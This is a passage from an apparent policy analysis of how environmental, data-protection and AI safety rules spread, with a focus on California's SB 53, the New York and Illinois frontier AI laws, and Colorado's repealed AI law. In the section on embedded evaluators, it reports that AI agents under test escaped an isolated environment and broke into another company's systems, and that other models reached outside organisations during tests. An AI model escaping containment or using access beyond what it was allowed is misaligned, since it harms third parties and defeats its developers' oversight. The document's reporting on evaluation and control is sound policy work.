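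Export context of *i* = Σⱼ (certified sites in country *j* × share of *i*'s exports going to *j*)

A country that sends 80% of its exports to a place with 1,000 certified sites, and the rest to a place with none, scores 800. Berliner and Prakash compared scores one standard deviation below and above the mean. For an otherwise average country with about as much corruption as Nigeria or Paraguay, the higher score was associated with 3.27 more certified sites. This was a noticeable but modest effect, since the median country had 18.

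Export markets made no significant difference for countries with as little corruption as Slovenia or Uruguay. Berliner and Prakash treat corruption as a sign of poor environmental enforcement. They argue that foreign customers who trust a country's regulators have little need for a private certificate, while an exporter in a badly regulated country needs some other way to show that it behaves well.

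Delmas and Montiel (2008), however, found no significant effect of trade among chemical firms in 113 countries between 2000 and 2003. Government commitment, activist groups and firms' experience with earlier voluntary standards mattered instead. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, pooled twenty years of published results and found substantial publication bias, meaning that journals had favoured studies that found an effect. Exports still had an effect after they corrected for this bias. Trade probably helped the standard to spread, but by less than the uncorrected results suggest.

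The result was a widely recognised certificate, which some buyers required of their suppliers, but no global law. The environmental benefit is less clear. Several studies found that certified sites polluted less or complied better with the law. But Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, concluded that certification's effectiveness depends on how strict a country's own regulations are.

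ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, takes the same approach, but customers have less leverage to spread it in frontier AI. A car company can drop a parts supplier that refuses to get certified, but a business that wants one of the most capable models has only a few sellers to choose from. The small number of developers could also weaken the audits. Berliner and Prakash mention anecdotal evidence that auditors rarely fail the firms that pay them, and an auditor with only five possible clients would have even more reason to keep each of them happy.

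### Data protection after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect, use and share personal data, took effect in May 2018. EU officials wanted it to influence other countries. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a critic of the EU's approach, quotes Věra Jourová, then the justice commissioner, as saying "We want to set the global standard".

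How many countries copied the GDPR depends on what counts as a copy. According to E-International Relations, an academic website, the vast majority of the 66 data-protection laws it discusses imitate the GDPR's principles and structure "in some way". That could mean anything from a near-translation to a few shared definitions, so 66 is not a count of copied texts. The GDPR also replaced a 1995 EU directive, and some laws that resemble the GDPR may have been based on that directive instead.

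Access to European data gave other governments a strong incentive to follow the EU. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, and a government can ease those restrictions by bringing its own law close to the EU's. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article on the AI Act, describes other countries as keen to meet the EU's demanding standards for this reason. Schwartz (2019), a law professor at Berkeley, gives more credit to the law's content and says the EU succeeded in a "marketplace of regulatory ideas". The two explanations are compatible, since a government that wants access to European data still has to persuade its own legislature.

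Enforcement is much harder to assess than the spread of a law's text. A legislature can copy a statute in one vote, but enforcing it requires a regulator with staff, money and some independence. Brazil passed a law similar to the GDPR in 2018, and most of it took effect in September 2020. A count of similar laws would have included Brazil from 2018, although its regulator couldn't impose penalties until August 2021.

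In the debate over whether copying EU-style rules was a good idea, ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a US technology think tank, argues that such rules burden companies in poorer countries and entrench their Western competitors. That burden depends partly on enforcement, because companies can ignore a law that nobody applies, though such a law also protects few people.

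The GDPR led to many similar national laws, each with its own regulator, rather than a single global rule. It still impressed European politicians enough that Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI in 2019, as Siegmann and Anderljung recount.

The comparison with data protection law is weakest for frontier models. Almost every country has companies that handle Europeans' personal data and would benefit from easier transfers, so its government has a reason to match EU law. Few countries have a frontier developer, and copying the EU's frontier rules wouldn't make it easier for companies in the others to sell in Europe.

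A developer can also delay a model in Europe while selling it elsewhere. It loses some European revenue but doesn't have to build a second model. Governments considering a strict rule then have to weigh the risk that their own citizens and businesses will get new models later than others do.

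## How did AI companies' voluntary commitments become law?

Companies adopted safety frameworks for frontier AI before any law required them, as with ISO 14001. California made the frameworks compulsory about two years after the first one appeared. Its law added penalties but left out the strongest promise companies had made.

### From the first frameworks to Seoul

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*, they promised to prioritise safety and security, share information about managing risks, and be open about their models' abilities and limitations.

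Those commitments didn't set a level of danger at which a company should hold a model back. To address this, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that December defined levels of dangerous capability and described the safeguards each level would need. Anthropic also pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks of this kind. They included Samsung in South Korea, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China, so the practice was no longer confined to a few American and British labs. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not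 develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

The companies also left themselves a way out. They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

### What the laws kept and what they dropped

Anthropic proposed turning the practice into law in July 2025, two months before California's governor signed SB 53. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company acknowledged that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks. It worried that companies could stop disclosing their safety practices as their models became more powerful, because nothing required them to continue.

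Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, whose legal text was only two pages long, would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their test results with each new model. It would also make it illegal for them to lie about compliance.

The EU published its Code of Practice in the same month. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

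The table compares the Seoul commitments with Anthropic's proposal and the law California passed.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | Anthropic's proposal (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a model if its risks stay above the company's threshold | Yes | No | Only if the company's own framework requires it |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Yes | No | The framework must cover it |
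| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report safety incidents to the government | No | No | Yes |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Civil penalty, with 30 days to fix the problem | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under California's law, a company has to hold back a dangerous model only if it promised to in its framework, and it can leave that promise out. The EU code is stricter on this point because its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

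CSIS found a similar pattern in the state bills, with legislatures passing those that resembled what companies were already doing while the more demanding ones failed. The frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included that requirement.

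California went beyond Anthropic's proposal in some respects. SB 53 requires incident reports and counts autonomous cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks, whereas Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk covered only weapons of mass destruction and models acting against the intent of their developers and users.

### Why would a company want its rivals bound?

A company that already follows a rule can gain from making it compulsory. Suppose one developer spends $50 million a year on safety testing and its rival spends $10 million. A law that holds both to the first developer's standard costs that developer nothing extra, while the rival has to spend another $40 million a year. The first developer also has less reason to cut its testing to compete with the rival.

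A law can also give companies one set of rules. Capitol News Illinois reports that an OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could adopt matching rules and so create "a de facto national direction of travel". A company selling the same model everywhere can comply much more easily with three similar state laws than with three different ones.

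Anthropic argued that mandatory disclosure would let the public tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones. A company that expects to compare well also has a reputational reason to support such a requirement.

Critics think this arrangement gives the companies too much influence. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes their complaint that letting AI companies write the rules is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

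SB 53's main duties don't apply to developers below its revenue threshold, so the law gives little support to the usual worry that incumbents will use regulation to keep newcomers out. The critics argue more convincingly that large companies helped set a standard they already met. Scott Wisor, whose group Secure AI helped shape the Illinois law, acknowledged in the story WTOP carried that an auditor under that law checks only whether a company follows its own framework. The company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

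A company's support for SB 53 is therefore weak evidence of its motives, because it would support the law whether it cared only about safety or only about raising its competitors' costs. Its position on rules that would burden the company itself is better evidence.

Anthropic pushed for amendments to the 2024 California bill meant to reduce the burden on developers. It then backed the milder state laws, but argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough. In June 2026 it asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay a dangerous model, according to Quartz (2026). The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The power to block releases would apply to Anthropic's models too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only wants rules it already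 meets. Still, a company risks little by proposing a strict law that Congress may never pass.

In 2023, OpenAI called for the government to license frontier models. A licence would have been a real obstacle to new competitors, so this position fits the worry about incumbents better than SB 53 does. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its annual outside audits. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

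Meta signed the Seoul commitments and, in September 2026, a voluntary accord at the White House. It refused to sign the EU code, which is tied to a law that regulators can enforce. These choices suggest that Meta prefers promises without legal consequences, although it may have refused because of the code's specific terms.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Voluntary commitments had a poor start. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Anthropic later let the institute test a model before release, and in August 2024 Anthropic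 and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the institute's American counterpart.

The project that graded companies on the Seoul commitments also found that performance was uneven. Such grades help compare companies, but a company can earn credit for publishing a document even if the reasoning in it is weak.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the reasoning in one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, whereas a checklist would have recorded only that Anthropic had published the report. The section was about AI systems speeding up AI research, and METR judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

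That same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition makes voluntary pledges fragile, because a company that pauses while others continue loses ground without necessarily making the world much safer.

The change also exposed a limit of the law. Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition increased. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic revised its policy, but it didn't stop the change because it lets companies choose their own safeguards. The law can still make it more visible when companies weaken their safeguards.

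If a state wants companies to keep a promise under competitive pressure, it has to write the promise itself into law, not just require companies to publish whatever they currently promise.

### Pledges to let evaluators inside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of outside organisations during tests.

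That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. These *embedded evaluators* would have nearly the same access as employees, so they could watch a model's training and question the staff. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

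On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
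- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

The accord requires less than Altman had promised, because it doesn't make companies give outside auditors the same access as employees. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. The signatories did accept that the measures might eventually become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The frameworks had also begun as promises and later become law.

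### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

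METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier.

Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. ISO 14001 auditors had a similar conflict of interest.

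METR published further reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting on 20 October and 5 November. The second, about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, prompted calls for new regulation. METR had reviewed an earlier risk report before the embedded arrangement existed, so we can't credit these reviews to the new access alone. But they show how an outside evaluator can give legislators evidence that a company's own report might not.

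OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them blamed their dismissal on how they had communicated with outside evaluators, an account OpenAI disputed. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI's agreements with the four groups vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will assess OpenAI's largest training run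 that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's role sounds closer to consulting than to an independent audit. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that those researchers are also the main audience for its findings.

The pilot gives outsiders far more time than they had after the Hugging Face attack, when investigators spent six days at OpenAI. But it doesn't give them employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff its evaluators may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but others have raised similar objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded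 the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems that nobody had thought to mention.

OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Four months is a reasonable length for a pilot, so it may be too early to call the pledge broken.

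OpenAI presented the pilot as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot plausibly met the accord, but noted that the announcement didn't mention chief executive Sam Altman's stronger pledge. The accord's weaker shared standard may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised, because the company could point to a commitment it was keeping.

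On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also called its safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had found.

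If a court accepts the deception claim, a company's public statements about safety could carry legal risk even where no AI law requires those statements. That would give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

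## Why did California's AI law spread when Colorado's did not?

California's SB 53 wrote into law what the major AI developers were already doing. Colorado's law, passed sixteen months earlier in May 2024, was more ambitious. It was the first comprehensive state AI law, and it would have required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. By July 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that borrowed heavily from SB 53, while Colorado had repealed its law before it took effect.

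Both states were first, so being first can't explain why only California's law spread. The two laws also differed in so many ways that comparing them directly is of limited use. But each state wrote two versions, one that failed and one that survived, and the changes between them help narrow down the explanations.

### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required far more of developers. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a model large enough to fall under the bill. A new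 Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve any change to which models the bill covered.

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed the bill, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Both the industry and the Democratic Party were divided, however. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) notes that Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported the bill, while the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it as a threat to innovation.

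Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated 29 September, that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its AI in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Colorado's governor had signed a law organised around those questions four months earlier, so readers of the message at the time might have expected California to copy Colorado.

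Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so his objection to singling them out can't explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. The two bills regulated much the same developers but imposed very different requirements on them.

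### The second attempt

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise on regulating frontier models. Their final report came out in June 2025. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for senators before their final vote, the experts wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and let employees raise concerns without retaliation. The report didn't endorse any bill, but SB 53 adopted all three ideas. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and vetoing a bill based on his own experts' advice would have been awkward.

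LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the duty to publish a safety framework. The Assembly passed the final version 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day. Senators had approved the final version of SB 1047 by a nearly identical vote of 30 to 9, according to the reference entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The legislature was willing to pass either bill, but the governor had to be persuaded.

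The September text was also weaker than earlier drafts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030. The committee had added that requirement only that July, on the experts' recommendation. Its earlier analysis of *SB 53* explains that the 2030 start would have given an auditing industry time to grow.

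The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Unions, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, though the committee warned that some groups' positions might not reflect the latest changes.

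Some press coverage treated the result as a victory for the companies. KQED headlined its story *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The concessions probably also made the text easier for other states to copy, because it had already withstood opposition from the industry in its home state.

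### How New York and Illinois used the text

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, was closer to SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Much like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. The legislature passed this version in June 2025.

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the RAISE Act's sponsors to bring it closer to SB 53. The revised version dropped the bar on deployment, narrowed incident reporting and lowered the fines. In many places it copied California's text directly, including most of the legislative findings and the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and foundation model. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025,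 and an amending bill in March 2026 wrote the agreed changes into law.

Hochul didn't explain publicly why she wanted California's version. Phillips-Robins and Singer think it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Their explanation fits a complaint from Gounardes's office about "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Matching California's law may also have had a legal advantage. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested before the signing that matching laws in two large states might hold up better against a federal attempt to override them.

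New York didn't copy all of California's SB 53. Its law creates a new office that can add transparency requirements by regulation, whereas California relied on existing agencies. It also leaves out SB 53's whistleblower protections, perhaps because other New York laws may already cover those employees.

Illinois moved much faster. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that SB 315 had sat idle for more than a year when its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed an amendment on 11 May 2026 that turned it into a frontier AI bill. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May, sixteen days after that first amendment. The five votes against came from Republicans, but the Republican leaders of both chambers signed on as sponsors. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the governor signed it on 6 July.

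Sixteen days is hardly enough time to write a technical law from scratch, but Illinois had California's SB 53 to work from. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, down to "theft by false pretense". It lists the same ten topics for a safety framework in the same order, and keeps California's sentence encouraging, but not requiring, developers to go beyond industry best practice. An earlier Illinois bill, summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), also followed SB 53's structure, including asking the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions.

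Illinois also took parts of its law from New York. Both states set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that their penalties also match, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The audit requirement in the Illinois law seems to come from California's SB 1047. That bill would have made a developer "annually retain a third-party auditor" to check its compliance, and the Illinois law uses nearly the same wording. Both texts require the developer to keep the audit report for five years after the model goes out of use. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the state's legislators cut a similar requirement from SB 53 in 2025, but Illinois still made it law.

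Some of the shared wording may come from a common adviser, since the Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53 and also helped shape the Illinois law. But Illinois legislators said they modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws in the hope of furthering a national standard, according to Capitol News Illinois. One state can't create a national standard by itself, so the earlier laws gave Illinois a reason to act as well as wording to copy.

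### Do three states hold 40% of the AI market?

Supporters of the Illinois law could point to market share to back up their hopes for a national standard. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but about 40% of the US AI market, WTOP reported.

The population figure is about right, since the three states have roughly 72 million of the country's 340 million people, or 21%. The lawmakers gave no source or definition for the market figure. 40% is probably too low as a share of AI company headquarters, because Newsom wrote in his veto message that California alone had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It looks too high as a share of customers. The three states produce only about a quarter of US economic output, so their people and businesses would have to spend far more on AI than others do.

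Still, the lawmakers' argument doesn't depend on the exact share, because few developers would give up access to a quarter of the US economy to avoid publishing a safety framework.

But the argument works almost as well for California alone. Illinois could add new duties, mainly the audit, and its own officials to enforce them.

Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in February 2026 that legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced bills overlapping with SB 53. The Utah bill failed, and by October neither Michigan nor Massachusetts had enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report published that month by the Washington think tank AEI, still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having done so.

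### How Colorado's law came apart

Colorado's law dealt with ordinary uses of AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as education, employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance (Alston & Bird, 2026). It regulated both the companies that develop these systems and the businesses that use them, so a hospital or landlord could have legal duties without having trained a model.

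Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law on 17 May 2024 despite doubts about it. He called for revisions before it took effect (National Law Review, 2026), and legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it (Mondaq, 2026). They postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In the meantime, the law drew significant criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

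xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department also went to court against it. Colorado's attorney general promised not to enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Neither step settled whether the law was constitutional. The litigation may have hurried legislators along, but they had been trying to rewrite the law long before xAI sued.

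Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original would have taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a law about transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision about someone. The replacement drops the general duty on businesses to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it.

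Colorado's replacement law still applies broadly, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), and it drops the original's exemption for small businesses that use AI. It makes special arrangements for health-care organisations, insurers, lenders and schools (Holland & Knight, 2026). It also still addresses discrimination, by voiding contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of AI tools. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad support from both parties.

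### Did other states copy Colorado?

Colorado had some influence before it changed course, though less than a list of similar bills would suggest.

Virginia came closest to adopting a law like Colorado's. In early 2025 its legislature passed a bill that shared the Colorado law's main concepts, including high-risk systems, consequential decisions and a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would be especially hard on smaller firms and startups without large compliance departments.

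In Texas, a December 2024 draft contained many of the same duties as Colorado's law, but the law enacted in June 2025 dropped most of them for private companies. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate, and a biased outcome alone isn't enough to prove that intent. Someone comparing only the final laws might not see a link to Colorado.

Connecticut's bills are weak evidence that Colorado's law spread, because Colorado seems to have followed Connecticut. State senator James Maroney had a similar bill before Connecticut's legislature in February 2024, about two months before Colorado's sponsors introduced theirs. Connecticut's Senate passed versions of it in 2024 and 2025, but the House, facing opposition from Governor Ned Lamont, never did. Any resemblance between Colorado's law and Connecticut's later SB 5 may therefore come from Maroney's own draft.

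Virginia and Texas legislators also worked on their bills while Colorado's governor was asking for changes to the law they were borrowing from, whereas California was keeping the law that New York and Illinois copied.

### Which explanations fit?

The table compares both versions of each state's law.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
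| Who must comply | A few developers, and firms that rent out computing power | A few developers | AI developers and the many businesses that use AI for important decisions | Still a broad range of businesses |
| Main duty | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Take care to prevent discrimination | Tell people about automated decisions and respect their rights |
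| Main concern | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Discrimination | Transparency about decisions |
| AI developers' response | OpenAI opposed it, Musk supported it | Anthropic supported it | xAI sued | xAI's suit was still pending |
| Result | Vetoed | In force, and two states borrowed from it | Repealed before it took effect | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

In both California and Colorado, a duty to prevent harm failed and a duty to disclose information survived. California's laws addressed catastrophic risk and Colorado's addressed discrimination, so the kind of duty seems to have mattered regardless of the harm. This helps explain which laws lasted in their own states, but it can't explain why other states copied SB 53, because Colorado's disclosure law is too new for them to have had much chance to copy it.

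**The number of companies covered** explains at most part of the difference. SB 1047 put its main duties on a handful of developers, but Newsom vetoed it. Colorado's replacement covers many businesses and passed easily. Covering few companies is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to pass, though it probably reduces the number of opponents.

Where those companies are may matter more. In any state, a law like Colorado's would have imposed costs on local hospitals, banks, insurers and employers, all of which can complain to their legislators. A frontier law imposes most of its costs on a few companies, and none of the best known has its headquarters in Illinois. An Illinois legislator could vote for SB 315 at little cost to local employers, which may be why nobody in the House voted against it. California had more to lose, and Newsom opened his veto message by praising its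 AI industry. Youngkin's concern for small firms is also consistent with this explanation.

But low local costs are not enough to get a frontier law passed. Most states have no frontier developer, so a law would cost them little, yet many have not passed one. Some may be free-riding on California's law, and party politics may also be part of the reason.

**Industry support** changed a great deal between California's SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 315, which restored a version of the audit requirement that California had dropped, so it wasn't simply backing the weakest law available. Companies may have accepted audits in 2026 because SB 315 didn't bar them from releasing risky models, or because they wanted the three states' rules to match. Either way, their support depended partly on the bill's contents, so we can't treat it as a separate cause. SB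 53 also passed despite opposition from trade groups.

The two states differ most visibly in framing, but framing is also the hardest explanation to test. Edly-Allen presented the Illinois law as a way to act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Few legislators want to oppose preventing a catastrophe, while people disagree sharply over what counts as discrimination and who should have to prove it. Musk's position fits this explanation. He supported SB 1047, a strict bill about catastrophic risk, and his company later sued to stop Colorado's discrimination law.

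The federal government also treated the two kinds of law differently. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that a leaked draft of President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law. The published order left SB 53 out and criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination instead.

SB 1047 was also about catastrophe, and that framing wasn't enough to save it. When Colorado's legislators shifted their law's focus away from discrimination, they also removed its most demanding duty, so we can't tell which change won the votes. Musk may likewise have objected to what Colorado's law required of xAI rather than to its purpose.

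Timing helped California. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, which left opponents little time to undo it. Colorado initially allowed about 21 months before its law took effect, then extended the delay, and opponents used three legislative sessions to press for changes. But that opposition partly caused the delays, so the delays can't fully explain it. New York and Illinois also chose long delays, and their laws could still face similar pressure before they take full effect.

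California's second advantage was that concern about frontier AI grew after SB 53 passed. When the Illinois governor signed SB 315, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited an AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a water utility that involved AI, and an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Illinois lawmakers might have wanted a frontier law in 2026 even if California had never passed one, although they would have needed another text to work from.

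Comparing California with Colorado can't separate the effect of framing from that of cost to local businesses, because California's law both focused on catastrophe and spared most local businesses. A discrimination law like Colorado's that applied only to the companies training the largest models would be a better test. Cost would look like the better explanation if other states copied that law as readily as New York and Illinois copied SB 53, and framing would if they ignored it.

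## Has the EU's AI Act spread beyond Europe?

In the spring of 2024, as Colorado was passing its first AI law, the EU adopted the AI Act, a much larger law that also singled out "high-risk" systems. The EU hoped other countries would follow. The Council of the EU, where member governments vote on laws, announced that the act "can set a global standard" (quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

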